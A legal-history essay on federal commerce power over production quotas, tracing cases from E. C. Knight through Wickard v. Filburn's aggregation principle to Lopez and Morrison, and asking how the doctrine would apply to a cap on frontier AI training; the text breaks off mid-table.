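# Federal commerce power over production quotas, from Wickard v. Filburn to a cap on frontier AI training

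## Federal power over production before 1942

A production quota is a legal ceiling on output, and a quota of zero is a ban. Congress has set quotas for wheat, tobacco, and other crops. The Supreme Court's best-known decision on such quotas is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which upheld a wheat quota even for grain that a farmer used on his own land. The Court had denied for four decades that Congress could control production, then reversed that position over the five years before *Wickard*.

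### A government of listed powers

The Constitution gives Congress a list of specific powers, called enumerated powers, and leaves the rest to the states or the people. Most of the list is in Article I, section 8. At the 1787 convention, Edmund Randolph of Virginia proposed a broader power to legislate wherever the separate states were incompetent to act, but the delegates chose to specify powers one by one. Justice George Sutherland recounted this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a decision about mining, and concluded that a good purpose never allows Congress to pass a law that its powers don't authorize.

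Two items on the list matter for quotas. The commerce power, in clause 3, lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations, "among the several States" and with Indian tribes. The Necessary and Proper Clause, in clause 18, lets it pass laws suited to carrying out its listed powers. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Court read this clause generously, holding that if the end lies within a listed power, Congress may choose any means that is appropriate, plainly adapted to the end and consistent with the rest of the Constitution. Much of the later argument is about whether a limit on growing wheat, which is not obviously a regulation of trade in wheat, is a means of regulating that trade.

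The states have a police power, the general power to legislate for health, safety and morals, and they can use it to set production quotas. Congress has no police power. Oklahoma rationed the output of its oil wells, and in 1932 the Supreme Court rejected a refiner's complaint that this interfered with interstate commerce. The justices reasoned that producing oil was not interstate commerce, even when the oil left the state at once. By the same reasoning, Congress could not set a production quota.

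### The line between production and commerce

The Supreme Court had already separated manufacture from commerce in *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* (1895). The federal government had sued under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, after the American Sugar Refining Company bought the stock of four Philadelphia refineries and gained nearly complete control of the country's sugar refining. The Court held, eight to one, that this was a monopoly in manufacture, which the act did not reach. "Commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it," wrote Chief Justice Melville Fuller. The justices were interpreting a statute, but they relied on a distinction they took from the Constitution. A federal ceiling on refined sugar would also have failed, because it would have controlled refining itself and affected the sugar trade only afterwards and, in Fuller's word, "indirectly".

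The Court worried that federal power would have no clear limit without this distinction. In *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888), it observed that the wheat grower of the Northwest plants with an eye on prices in Liverpool, New York and Chicago. It reasoned that if producing for a distant market counted as commerce, Congress would govern farming, fishing, mining and every other industry. The argument is serious because almost all production is for a market somewhere, and anyone who would let Congress regulate it has to explain what is left for the states.

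Congress could try to avoid the problem by regulating the shipment of goods instead of their production. A 1916 law banned the interstate shipment of goods from any factory that, within the previous thirty days, had employed children under fourteen or had worked fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds more than eight hours a day. A North Carolina father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill sued to stop its enforcement, and five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with him in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). The Court had earlier upheld bans on the interstate transport of lottery tickets, impure food and other things. Justice William Day explained that in those cases the transport itself helped to bring about the harm, whereas cloth made by children was itself harmless. He concluded that the law's necessary effect was to regulate hours of labor inside the states, which was a matter for the states.

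This ruling limited Congress's power to impose quotas more than the sugar case had. Congress already could not cap the harvest, and now it apparently could not forbid shipping the excess either, since the excess bushels were no more harmful than the rest.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that Congress could not directly regulate methods of production, and supposed that nobody denied it. But he argued that regulating commerce means prohibiting some of it, and that a law that does only this does not become invalid because of its effects within the states, however obvious. Congress had taxed state bank notes out of circulation and put a prohibitive tax on margarine colored to look like butter, and the Court had upheld both taxes without examining Congress's purpose. On Holmes's view, Congress could stop excess wheat at the state line but could not tell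 a farmer what to plant.

*Carter Coal* also rejected the argument from size. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 taxed coal at the mine at 15 percent and returned most of the tax to companies that accepted a code on wages, hours and prices. The tax applied even to "captive" coal, which a company mined for its own use. vLex's encyclopedia entry *Carter v. Carter Coal Co. 298 U.S. 238 (1936)* notes that the law did not limit tonnage. The Court still struck it down as a regulation of production, and an actual quota on coal would have been easier to strike down.

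The government had argued that strikes and wage disputes in the mines greatly affected interstate commerce. Sutherland accepted that all production for interstate sale has some effect on commerce, but he required the effect to be direct, which depended on how it came about, regardless of its size. If one man's single ton of coal affects commerce indirectly, the Court reasoned, then "the effect does not become direct by multiplying the tonnage". Under that rule, nobody could defend a quota by adding up the output of every mine or farm in the country.

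### Paying farmers to grow less

Congress had meanwhile tried to raise crop prices by reducing harvests. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, farmers could sign voluntary contracts with the federal government and receive subsidies for growing less of certain crops, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Butler*. A special tax on processors, such as mill owners and cotton gin operators, was to pay for the subsidies.

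In January 1936, four months before the coal decision, the Court struck this programme down by six votes to three in *United States v. Butler* (1936). It defined a tax as money raised to support the government, which does not include money taken from one group to spend on another. Justice Owen Roberts treated the tax and the payments as parts of one plan to control farm output, a power he said belonged to the states. A Michigan Law Review note, *Constitutional Law* (1936), called the decision the most important in recent years.

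*Butler* was a case about taxing and spending, and the government did not defend the programme under the commerce power. But the decision shows how far the old distinction reached. The Court struck down the programme because its object was production, even though any farmer could refuse to take part. *Butler, United States v. 297 U.S. 1 (1936)*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the opinion "monumentally inept". The Court reserved control of farm production to the states, but no state could do this alone, since growers elsewhere would enjoy the higher price and could plant more in response.

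### The turn, 1937 to 1941

The change began with a case against the steel company Jones & Laughlin. The company had fired ten workers for promoting a union at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the National Labor Relations Board, which Congress had created in 1935, ordered it to stop such discrimination, according to Teaching American History's *National Labor Relations Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* The company lost in the Supreme Court in April 1937, five to four. Under the reasoning of *Carter Coal* it should have won, because steelmaking is production and the relation between employer and employee is local. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress may control activities within one state if they have "a close and substantial relation" to interstate commerce and controlling them is essential or appropriate to protect that commerce. Open Casebook's *NLRB v.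 Jones & Laughlin (1937)* singles out this passage as the key to the case. A year later Hughes added that the test was necessarily one of degree, whereas Sutherland had said in 1936 that degree had no bearing on the question.

This did not by itself justify quotas. The Board argued that preventing strikes keeps goods moving, because a mill on strike ships no steel. A quota, by contrast, immediately reduces the amount that moves. Congress therefore had to explain how restricting trade could improve it, and it did so in the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938. It found that farmers could not market their crops in an orderly way without help, and that they dumped excessive supplies on the national market, creating a glut that obstructed commerce and drove down prices.

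The 1938 act worked through marketing quotas, ceilings on the crop that a farm could market without penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mulford v. Smith* (1939) describes the procedure for tobacco. If the Secretary of Agriculture found in November that the total supply exceeded a reserve level set by a formula in the act, he proclaimed a national quota for the next marketing year. The growers then voted, and the quota lapsed if more than a third of them opposed it. Otherwise the Secretary divided the quota among the states, largely by their production over the previous five years, and local farmer committees divided each state's share among its farms. When a farm sold more than its share at auction, the warehouse owed a penalty of half the market price of the excess and could deduct it from the farmer's payment.

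Growers in Georgia and Florida sued. They had learned their quotas only days before the 1938 auctions, after the crop was harvested, and faced about $374,000 in penalties. They argued that the act was a plan to control agricultural production, which *Butler* had held to be beyond Congress's power. Roberts, who had written *Butler*, wrote the opinion rejecting their claim. He reasoned that the act set no limit on acreage and no penalty for growing. It regulated tobacco at the auction warehouse, "the throat where tobacco enters the stream of commerce". At least two-thirds of the tobacco sold there was for immediate shipment to another state or abroad, and because nobody could tell in advance which lots would be shipped, the rule had to cover every sale to be effective. Roberts also reasoned that if Congress may prohibit a branch of interstate commerce altogether, it may limit the quantity.

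Justice Pierce Butler replied in dissent that farmers raise tobacco only to sell it, so a penalty on selling is a penalty on raising. His economic argument is hard to answer. Roberts did point out that growers could store their excess and sell it in a later year, though these growers had nowhere to store it. Still, the distinction between growing and marketing mattered legally. The Court upheld the quota because it applied to sales, so the decision did not settle whether Congress could regulate a crop that stayed on the farm.

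Two years later the Court dropped most of what remained of the old distinction. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and required extra pay after 44 hours a week. Prosecutors charged a Georgia lumber manufacturer under two of the Act's prohibitions. One barred shipping goods across state lines if the workers who made them had been paid less than the Act required, and the other barred employing people on such terms to produce goods for interstate commerce. The government argued that no state could raise its labor standards much above its neighbors' while their producers competed in the same market.

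In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld both prohibitions. To uphold the ban on shipment, it overruled *Hammer* and adopted the position in Holmes's dissent. The Court held that the motive and purpose of a regulation of interstate commerce are for Congress to judge, and that courts have no control over them. A law that stops goods at the state line is therefore a valid use of the commerce power even if Congress's real concern is health, morals or factory conditions. Congress still had no police power, but it could now pursue many of the same ends by regulating trade, subject to the Constitution's other prohibitions.

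The ruling on employment mattered more for quotas, since this part of the act applied before anything was shipped. The Court held that because Congress had validly decided to keep certain goods out of interstate commerce, it could use reasonable means to do so, including controlling activities within a single state. This applied the logic of *McCulloch* to production that *Carter Coal* had called purely local. The justices also held that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states or the people, does not stop Congress from using appropriate means to exercise a power it has. Oxford University Press' *United States v. Darby*, a casebook chapter, describes the outcome as unlimited power to regulate the production of any good intended for interstate shipment. "Unlimited" is too strong, since the Bill of Rights still applied, but the description correctly restricts the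 power to goods the producer intended or expected to move across state lines.

### Output that nobody sells

A farmer who grinds his own wheat for bread does not meet that condition. The reasoning of *Mulford* does not cover him because he sells nothing, and *Darby* does not because he expects to ship nothing. The steel decision gave the government its best argument, because Hughes had asked about effects on commerce rather than sales, but the steel in that case did leave Pennsylvania. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it had never upheld federal control of production where no part of the product was meant for interstate commerce or mixed with goods that were. The farm law itself did not at first treat eating one's own wheat as marketing it. Its 1938 text, as reproduced by Lone Dissent, an archive of Supreme Court briefs, defined marketing wheat as disposing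 of it "by sale, barter, or exchange".

A limit on training artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Software repeatedly gives the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, usually on a large number of specialized chips. Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A law that capped the size or number of runs, or suspended them for a time, as bills proposed in 2026 to halt AI development would do, would be a production quota on models instead of crops. A run may take place inside one building in one state, and there is no finished product to sell until it ends. The developer may then sell access to the model across the country, keep it for its own staff, or discard it. Congress would therefore be regulating production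 before any sale, and sometimes the production of models that are never sold.

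## The wheat quota case and the aggregation principle

Congress brought wheat used on the farm under the quota in two steps. In July 1940 it widened the definition of marketing to include feeding wheat to poultry or livestock, if the farmer then sold the animals or their products. In May 1941 it put a penalty on all wheat a farmer threshed from excess acreage, even wheat he kept for flour or seed. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, sued, and in November 1942 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Wickard v. Filburn*. The decision is the best-known source of the aggregation principle, which lets Congress regulate a local act that has only a trivial effect on interstate commerce if all acts of its kind together have a substantial one.

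### How the wheat quota worked

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 controlled wheat through a national acreage allotment, which the Secretary of Agriculture announced each year for the next crop. Officials divided the allotment among states, then counties, then farms. They also assigned each farm a normal yield in bushels per acre so they could convert its acreage into bushels.

A binding quota came into force only in years of surplus. If the Secretary expected the wheat supply on July 1 to exceed a normal year's domestic use and exports by more than 35 percent, he had to announce this by May 15, and a national marketing quota followed. As with tobacco, the growers then voted, and they could block the quota if more than a third of the votes were against it. The wheat vote had to take place before June 10. Farmers who grew winter wheat, as Filburn did, knew their acreage allotment when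 they sowed in the fall but didn't find out until the following spring whether they would have to pay for exceeding it.

The vote took place on May 31, 1941, and 81 percent of those voting favored the quota. According to Chen's *The Story of Wickard v. Filburn* (2008), Ohio's farmers voted against it, but the national majority bound them too.

Five days before the vote, Congress had approved increases in both the subsidy and the penalty. The subsidy consisted of nonrecourse government loans, which wheat growers could settle by giving up the wheat instead of repaying, so the loan rate worked as a minimum price. Chen explains that a higher minimum price leads farmers to grow more, which is why price supports nearly always come with limits on supply. The penalty rose from 15 cents a bushel to 49 cents, half the basic loan rate of about 98 cents. A farmer could avoid it by storing the excess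 under official rules or giving it to the Secretary. Farms with no more than fifteen acres of wheat were exempt.

### Filburn's wheat

Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry in Montgomery County, near Dayton. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, officials allotted him 11.1 acres for his 1941 wheat crop, with a normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre, and he sowed 23 acres.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
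|---|---|---|
| Excess acreage | 23 − 11.1 | 11.9 acres |
| Excess wheat | 11.9 × 20.1 | 239 bushels |
| Penalty | 239 × $0.49 | $117.11 |

Chen puts the whole harvest at 462 bushels, which left 223 bushels within the quota. Filburn did not pay the penalty, store the excess or deliver it, so the county committee refused him a marketing card. Because he had no card, anyone who bought his wheat risked having to pay the penalty. The government also had a lien, or legal claim, on his entire crop until he paid.

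Filburn's farm, as the opinion describes it, was something like a small business. He usually sold part of his wheat, fed part to his cattle and poultry, ground some into flour and kept the rest as seed. He also sold milk, eggs and some of the animals, and Chen, drawing on a letter from Filburn's daughter, reports about 75 customers a day. Popular accounts often describe him instead as a man whom the government punished for baking his own bread. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1942*, for example, describes 23 acres of wheat "for use within his own home". Neither side stated expressly what he meant to do with the 1941 crop, but his family could hardly have eaten the excess 239 bushels, which weigh about seven tons.

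The exemption for small farms is further evidence that bread was not the main concern. At Filburn's yield, fifteen acres would have produced about 300 bushels, so the quota was unlikely to affect a family that grew wheat only to eat. The case was mainly about animal feed. When a farmer feeds wheat to hens and sells their eggs, the wheat reaches the market as eggs, and federal regulation of it is less surprising than regulation of bread baked and eaten at home. Still, once Filburn's farm was over the limit, the law also covered the flour in his kitchen, and the Court made no exception for it.

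Filburn won at first in federal district court, where two of the three judges ruled for him without discussing the commerce power. They objected that Secretary Claude Wickard, in a radio address on May 19, had mentioned the coming increase in loans but not the higher penalty, and that Congress had changed the rules after planting. Judge Florence Allen dissented and would have upheld the act under the commerce power.

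The Supreme Court called the complaint about the speech frivolous because nothing showed that it had misled any voter. It also rejected Filburn's claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. The penalty became due at threshing, after the law had changed, and he could have avoided it by cutting the excess wheat and feeding it as hay. The justices also doubted that he had lost money overall. In 1941, farmers who cooperated with the programme received an average of about $1.16 a bushel, while the world price was 40 cents. At those prices, a cooperating farm that sold 223 bushels earned about $169 more than it would have on the world market, an amount larger than Filburn's penalty.

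### Jackson's argument

The justices heard the case in May 1942 and then ordered a second argument on a single question, whether Congress could regulate wheat that a farmer consumed on his own farm. The government now presented the quota as a limit on total supply. It argued that to control the amount and price of wheat on the market, Congress also had to control the wheat that stayed on farms. Filburn's lawyers replied that calling a farmer's own feed, seed and food a form of competition made the idea of competition absurd.

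Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, began by replacing the old categories of "production" and "indirect" effects on commerce with a test based on an activity's actual economic effect. He then argued for such an effect in five steps.

1. Congress may regulate the prices of goods in interstate commerce, and also practices that affect those prices. The Court had established this in earlier cases.
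2. A main purpose of the act was to raise the price of wheat by limiting the volume that could affect the market. A government can support a price by increasing demand as effectively as by reducing supply.
3. Wheat kept on the farm competes with wheat for sale in two ways. A farmer with threshed grain in store may sell it when the price rises, which checks the rise. If he never sells it, he still has no need to buy wheat that he would otherwise have bought.
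4. The amounts were large. Consumption on the farm was the most variable part of the demand for wheat and appeared to vary by more than 20 percent of average production, while the amounts used as food and seed changed little.
5. One farmer's contribution may be trivial, but "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial". Congress may therefore regulate each of them.

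The fifth step is the aggregation principle. In *Carter Coal* the Court had said that an indirect effect does not become direct by multiplying the tonnage. Jackson instead counted the combined effect of many farmers like Filburn. Chen points out that *Darby* had already observed that the competition of many small producers may have a great total effect. Earlier in 1942, in *United States v. Wrightwood Dairy*, the Court had also upheld federal price regulation of milk that a dairy bought and sold entirely within Illinois, because it competed with milk from other states. Filburn's case was new because it involved a product that the producer might never sell.

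To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose that farmers sell 700 million bushels of wheat a year, and that half a million farms each grow 200 bushels over their quotas and feed them to their own animals. One farm's 200 bushels equal one part in 3.5 million of the wheat sold, too little for any buyer to notice. Together, the farms use 100 million bushels, a seventh of the amount sold. If they had bought that feed instead, the market would have had to supply a seventh more wheat, and the price would have risen. A quota that exempted all these farms could therefore fail badly.

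Whether the effect is substantial depends on which acts a court adds up. If each of those farms used ten bushels for the family's bread, the total would be only five million bushels, less than one percent of sales, and a court that looked at bread alone might find no substantial effect. Jackson added up all the wheat consumed on farms because that was what Congress had chosen to regulate. The Court made this deference explicit in *Maryland v. Wirtz* (1968), which Chen quotes. It held that judges may not exclude individual cases as trivial from a class of activities that Congress has rationally defined.

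Aggregation matters only when each producer is small. The steel company that lost in 1937 was large enough that a strike at its plants would disrupt interstate commerce, so the Court did not need to add the effects of other companies.

### Motels, restaurants and loan sharks

According to Chen, the decision was a minor New Deal case in its own time, and some lower courts were slow to apply it. As late as 1966, the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had held that the Constitution exempted wheat grown at state prisons and mental hospitals.

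The principle became more important when Congress used the commerce power for purposes other than managing supply and prices. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants, and the Court upheld the ban that year in *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* and *Katzenbach v. McClung*. One restaurant that turns away Black customers has little effect on trade among the states, but in *McClung* the Court quoted Jackson's sentence about trivial contributions and held that Congress could consider the combined effect of all such restaurants. In the motel case it also relied on Congress's older power to keep the channels of interstate commerce free of "immoral and injurious uses".

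The two decisions also limited judges to asking whether Congress had a rational basis for finding that the activity affected interstate commerce, and whether it had chosen reasonable means. *McClung* added that a law could stand without formal findings by Congress. A challenger therefore has to show that Congress could not reasonably have seen a connection with interstate commerce, and cannot do so by pointing out how small their own business is.

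In *Perez v. United States* (1971) the Court applied the aggregation principle to crime. The Consumer Credit Protection Act made extortionate lending a federal offense, and prosecutors used it against a loan shark without alleging that his extortion was more than local. The Court held that Congress could regulate loan sharks as a class even if one man's dealings were trivial.

*Perez* goes further than the wheat case in one respect. Congress had regulated wheat on the farm to protect its market price, and exempting that wheat would have damaged a scheme for a plainly interstate trade. The ban on extortionate lending protected no such quota or price, but the Court upheld it because of the crimes' combined effect on commerce. Lending money is at least a business, however. When Congress banned guns near schools, the Court refused in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) to extend aggregation to mere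 possession.

### Jackson's own doubts

Justice Jackson, who wrote the opinion, did not know where its principle would stop. Cushman (2000), in *Formalism and Realism in Commerce Clause Jurisprudence*, used Jackson's private papers to trace how he reached his conclusion. After the first argument, in May 1942, Jackson drafted two opinions that would have sent the case back to the trial court for more evidence. He thought the facts both sides had agreed on did not show that wheat grown for use on the farm substantially affected interstate commerce. A farmer who could not feed his own wheat to his animals might sell them instead of buying feed, and one who could not eat his own wheat might turn to corn pone, grits or hominy. Four other justices agreed to the second draft.

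The third step of the published argument assumes that farmers without their own wheat will buy someone else's. Jackson wanted to know how many would, but the final opinion has no figure, which is a real weakness in the argument.

The justices then decided to hear the case again, and over the summer Jackson changed his mind in a series of memoranda to his law clerk. Economic effects, he wrote, spread outward like the rings from a stone thrown into water, and courts had no standard for deciding when they became too weak to matter. Fuel oil competes with coal, both compete with electricity, and all three compete with every other product for the consumer's dollar. Jackson concluded that a judge who tried to draw a line would be making economic policy, which was a job for Congress.

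Cushman shows that the economic data in the November opinion came from the same agreed facts that Jackson had found inadequate in May. Jackson had changed his question from whether home-grown wheat had a substantial effect on commerce to whether Congress "may properly have considered" that it did.

Cushman also explains why the Court had not faced the problem sooner. In the *Shreveport* case of 1914, it had allowed federal control of railroad rates within Texas because they affected interstate traffic. That reasoning could in principle have covered any local product that competed with an interstate one. But until 1934 the Court held that due process protected most businesses from price regulation, with exceptions for railroads, stockyards, grain elevators and a few others. Once the Court dropped that restriction, nothing confined the *Shreveport* reasoning to railroads. By the spring of 1942,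 the *Columbia Law Review* had noted that every product on the market competes with every other for part of total demand.

In a letter to Jackson on December 17, his friend Sherman Minton, a federal appeals judge, predicted that the new test of a "substantial" effect would be as troublesome to apply as the old test of a "direct" one, and suggested that the Court throw out the old cases openly (Minton, 1942). Jackson (1942) replied four days later that, to be brutally frank, the Court would probably accept Congress's judgment whenever Congress thought there was an effect on interstate commerce. He knew of "no place where we can bound the doctrine of competition", but he added that the effect was easy to see in Filburn's case.

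A private letter is not law, and the published opinion contains an economic argument specific to wheat, which later judges could treat as a requirement. Cushman nevertheless doubts that the opinion contains any limit a court could enforce. An earlier article, Cushman (1992), dates the real break in commerce power law to 1941 and 1942, after President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed new justices, rather than to the 1937 steel decision. Chen thinks the wheat case mattered less because *Darby* had already made most of the change, and he quotes Robert Stern, one of the government's lawyers in the case, who thought *Wickard* added little to *Darby*. Chen is probably right about the doctrine, since the step from *Darby* was short. But the papers Cushman found show that Jackson took that step only after he had given up trying to check Congress's economics.

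The war may have influenced the justices as well. In Legal History Blog's *Chen on Wickard v. Filburn* (2008), a legal historian faults Chen for leaving out the Second World War's effect on the Court's view of the commerce power. Even the Secretary's radio address was titled "Wheat Farmers and the Battle for Democracy".

### Whether anything lies outside the principle

Filburn's lawyers warned in 1942 that the government's theory would nullify the Constitution's limits one after another, and critics have repeated the warning since. The law review article *ObamaCare and the Original Meaning of the Commerce Clause* argues that Congress now has nearly unrestrained discretion, because it could reasonably find that almost any activity has a substantial effect once it adds up every instance nationwide.

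If aggregation has no further condition, it is hard to deny that Congress may regulate almost anything people do, since nearly every activity takes time or money that could have been spent on something else. People who cook at home reduce the demand for restaurant meals, and people who mend their clothes reduce the demand for new ones. Across millions of people, these reductions are large. If Congress may regulate all such conduct, it has something close to the police power that the Constitution withholds from it.

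Jackson's opinion does not exclude these cases, because it allows Congress to regulate a local activity "whatever its nature" if its economic effect is substantial. The requirement that the activity itself be economic came from *Lopez*, and Chen calls it the kind of distinction that *Wickard* had rejected.

### What "commerce" meant in 1787

Other critics argue that Congress never had power over production. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Lopez*, wrote that when the states ratified the Constitution, "commerce" meant selling, buying and bartering, along with transport for those purposes. He cited dictionaries of the period and argued that people then contrasted commerce with manufacturing and agriculture. He also argued that if Congress could regulate everything that affects commerce, many of the other powers the Constitution lists for it would be superfluous.

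In *The Original Meaning of the Commerce Clause*, Barnett (2001) examined every appearance of "commerce" in the records of the 1787 convention, the ratification debates and *The Federalist Papers*. Wherever the context showed a specific meaning, it was the narrow one. He found no example of the broader meaning that Grant Nelson and Robert Pushaw had defended in 1999, "any gainful activity", which would include farming. He also concluded that "regulating" domestic commerce meant setting rules for how people trade and did not include forbidding them to trade.

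On Barnett's reading, the wheat quota is unconstitutional for two reasons. Growing wheat is not commerce, and the quota amounts to a ban on production above the limit, which the commerce power does not allow. The tobacco quota in *Mulford* would also be unconstitutional, even though it applied only to sales, as would the ban on shipping goods that the Court upheld in *Darby*. Chen thought it unrealistic to expect the Court to restore a sharp line between commerce and farming, manufacturing or mining.

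Nelson and Pushaw drew heavily on two older books, one of which deliberately used sources unconnected with the Constitution to avoid the bias of people arguing about it. Barnett prefers the constitutional debates because they show how people understood "commerce" in the Constitution itself. His survey is good evidence that the word usually meant trade, but weaker evidence that it could not mean more, since people discussing trade policy will naturally use it for trade. Pushaw and Nelson returned to the argument in 2002, and an annotated reading list from Georgetown Law summarizes their case for broad senses of "commerce", "among the several States" and "regulate". Yet all three agree that even the broadest meaning history can justify gives Congress much less power than the Court now allows.

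Balkin (2010) offers a more ambitious defense of modern law. He argues that the framers wanted Congress to act wherever the states are separately incompetent, or wherever one state's action, or conflicting actions by several, would harm the nation. On this reading, the commerce power covers activities whose effects spill over from one state to another. It also covers collective action problems, in which each state does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Randolph proposed a similar power at the convention. Sutherland had inferred from the delegates' final list of powers that they rejected such a power, but Balkin uses it to interpret the commerce power.

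Balkin's critics think he started from the result he wants. Natelson and Kopel (2011) answer that the original meaning does not depend on whether it fits Balkin's preferences about the welfare state. Barnett (2012), in *Jack Balkin's Interaction Theory of "Commerce"*, objects that Balkin ignores massive evidence of how people used the word "commerce". He also argues that a resolution from a convention that met in secret is the wrong place to look for the original meaning of the clause.

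The historical debate matters less to Filburn's case than either side tends to suggest, because Jackson wrote that Congress could regulate growing feed even if it "may not be regarded as commerce". He relied on *Wrightwood Dairy*, where the Court had said that Congress may regulate local activities if doing so is an appropriate means of regulating interstate trade. That is the reasoning of *McCulloch* under the Necessary and Proper Clause. A critic who proves that commerce meant only trade must still show that limiting the harvest is not a proper means of controlling the trade in wheat. Barnett rejects the view that Congress may regulate whatever affects commerce, but a survey of how people used the word "commerce" cannot settle whether the means is proper.

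### Collective action and political checks

The collective action argument does not depend on Balkin's history. In an average year sixteen states grew more wheat than they used, and the other thirty-two relied on them. A surplus state that cut its harvest alone would mainly have helped its rivals. Individual farmers had a similar incentive to let others cut production. Each gained from the high price that the quota supported, and could gain more by growing extra grain for his own animals. Jackson noted in a footnote that the four large exporters, Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States, were all federations whose national governments regulated wheat.

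This is a good reason for a national quota, and it also suggests where federal power might end. In *Balkin on "Commerce" and my thoughts on Originalism and the Commerce Power*, Blackman quotes Balkin as saying that Congress has no commerce power where it cannot reasonably claim that an activity produces spillovers between states or a collective action problem, and where no network of transportation or communication is involved. This rule would exclude some purely local matters, but few state policies have no effect on neighboring states, and the word "reasonably" leaves most of the judgment to Congress.

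Citing Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Jackson wrote that effective restraints on the commerce power must come from politics rather than the courts. He told his clerk that the same people elect state and federal officers, and would be unlikely to send representatives to Washington to take away powers they elect state officials to exercise. The quota favored farmers who specialized in wheat over farmers who could have provided for themselves, but Jackson regarded this as a conflict of interests for Congress to resolve.

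Political checks are weakest for people in Filburn's position. Ohio's farmers voted against the quota and still had to obey it. In May 1942, Cushman reports, Jackson wrote to Chief Justice Harlan Stone that the federal compact was "pretty meaningless if Congress is to be sole judge" of its own commerce power. By the end of the summer, however, he believed that judges would draw the line badly and that voters could punish a Congress that went too far. He may have been right on both counts, but the Constitution lists Congress's powers in order to restrain it even when voters approve.

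## Which activities may be aggregated after Lopez and Morrison

For more than fifty years after the New Deal, the Supreme Court struck down no significant federal law for exceeding the commerce power. Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez* dates the end of that period to 1995, when five justices struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. In 2000 the same five struck down part of a law on violence against women. Both cases limited the aggregation principle, though neither involved a quota, because the majority now asked what kind of activity was being aggregated.

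### A gun at a high school

On March 10, 1992, Alfonso Lopez, a twelfth-grade student, brought a concealed .38 caliber handgun and five bullets to Edison High School in San Antonio. School officials had received an anonymous tip, and Lopez admitted having the gun. Texas charged him under state law but dropped the case the next day, when federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. The act made it a crime to knowingly possess a gun on school grounds or within 1,000 feet of them. A federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release.

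An appeals court reversed the conviction because Congress had not shown how guns near schools affected interstate commerce. The Supreme Court affirmed on broader grounds, five to four, in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices O'Connor, Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas. Justices Stevens, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer dissented.

Rehnquist sorted the Court's earlier decisions into three categories of things that Congress may regulate:

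- **The channels of interstate commerce**, meaning the routes by which goods and people travel between states. Congress may keep goods out of them, as it did with the ban on shipments that the Court upheld in *Darby*.
- **The instrumentalities of interstate commerce, and persons or things in it**, such as aircraft, trains and cargo on its way to another state. Congress may protect these even from a purely local threat, such as a thief who steals from an interstate shipment.
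- **Activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.** Earlier opinions had wavered over whether any effect would do, and Rehnquist settled on a substantial one.

Courts need the aggregation principle only for the third category, activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. If Congress forbids a farmer to ship excess wheat to another state, it regulates a channel of commerce, and a court need not consider how much wheat other farmers ship. The penalty on wheat that Filburn kept at home could rest only on the substantial effects test. The same was true of the school gun ban in Lopez, which did not regulate the shipment of guns or protect anything in transit.

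### The four considerations

In Lopez (1995), Rehnquist considered four factors in deciding whether the gun ban passed the substantial effects test. He listed them as a numbered test only in Morrison, five years later.

In Lopez, Chief Justice Rehnquist asked whether the regulated activity was economic. He described the activities in earlier cases upholding federal control as economic, including local coal mining, loan sharking, restaurants, hotels and home-grown wheat. Possessing a gun near a school was not economic activity, and the federal ban on it was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity that would fail without it.

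He also looked for a jurisdictional element, a clause in the statute that requires prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. The gun ban had none, so the government did not have to show that Lopez or his gun had ever left Texas.

He then considered congressional findings. Congress normally need not make formal findings, but they can help judges see an effect that is not obvious. Congress made none when it passed the ban. It added some in 1994, while the case was before the Supreme Court, but the government chose not to rely on them.

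The last consideration was the length of the causal chain between the activity and interstate commerce. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs across the country and discourages travel to dangerous areas. It also argued that frightened students learn less and become less productive workers, which weakens the national economy. Rehnquist replied that the Court would have to "pile inference upon inference" to connect guns in schools to interstate commerce this way.

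### A lawsuit over rape

Christy Brzonkala enrolled at Virginia Tech in 1994. She alleged that two football players, Antonio Morrison and James Crawford, raped her within half an hour of meeting her that September. The university found Morrison guilty of sexual assault and suspended him for two semesters, then held a second hearing and changed the offense to "using abusive language". A senior official later set the punishment aside as excessive. Brzonkala learned from a newspaper that Morrison was coming back, and she left the university.

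She sued both men under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, which let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers for damages in federal or state court. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the five Supreme Court justices of the *Lopez* majority held that the Commerce Clause did not give Congress the power to create this remedy. They also rejected an argument under the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains states rather than private attackers.

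Rehnquist, writing again for the majority, applied the same four considerations. The table adds the wheat quota for comparison.

| | Wheat quota (1942) | Guns near schools (1995) | Gender-motivated violence (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity? | Yes, as the Court described it in 1995 | No | No |
| Jurisdictional element? | No | No | No |
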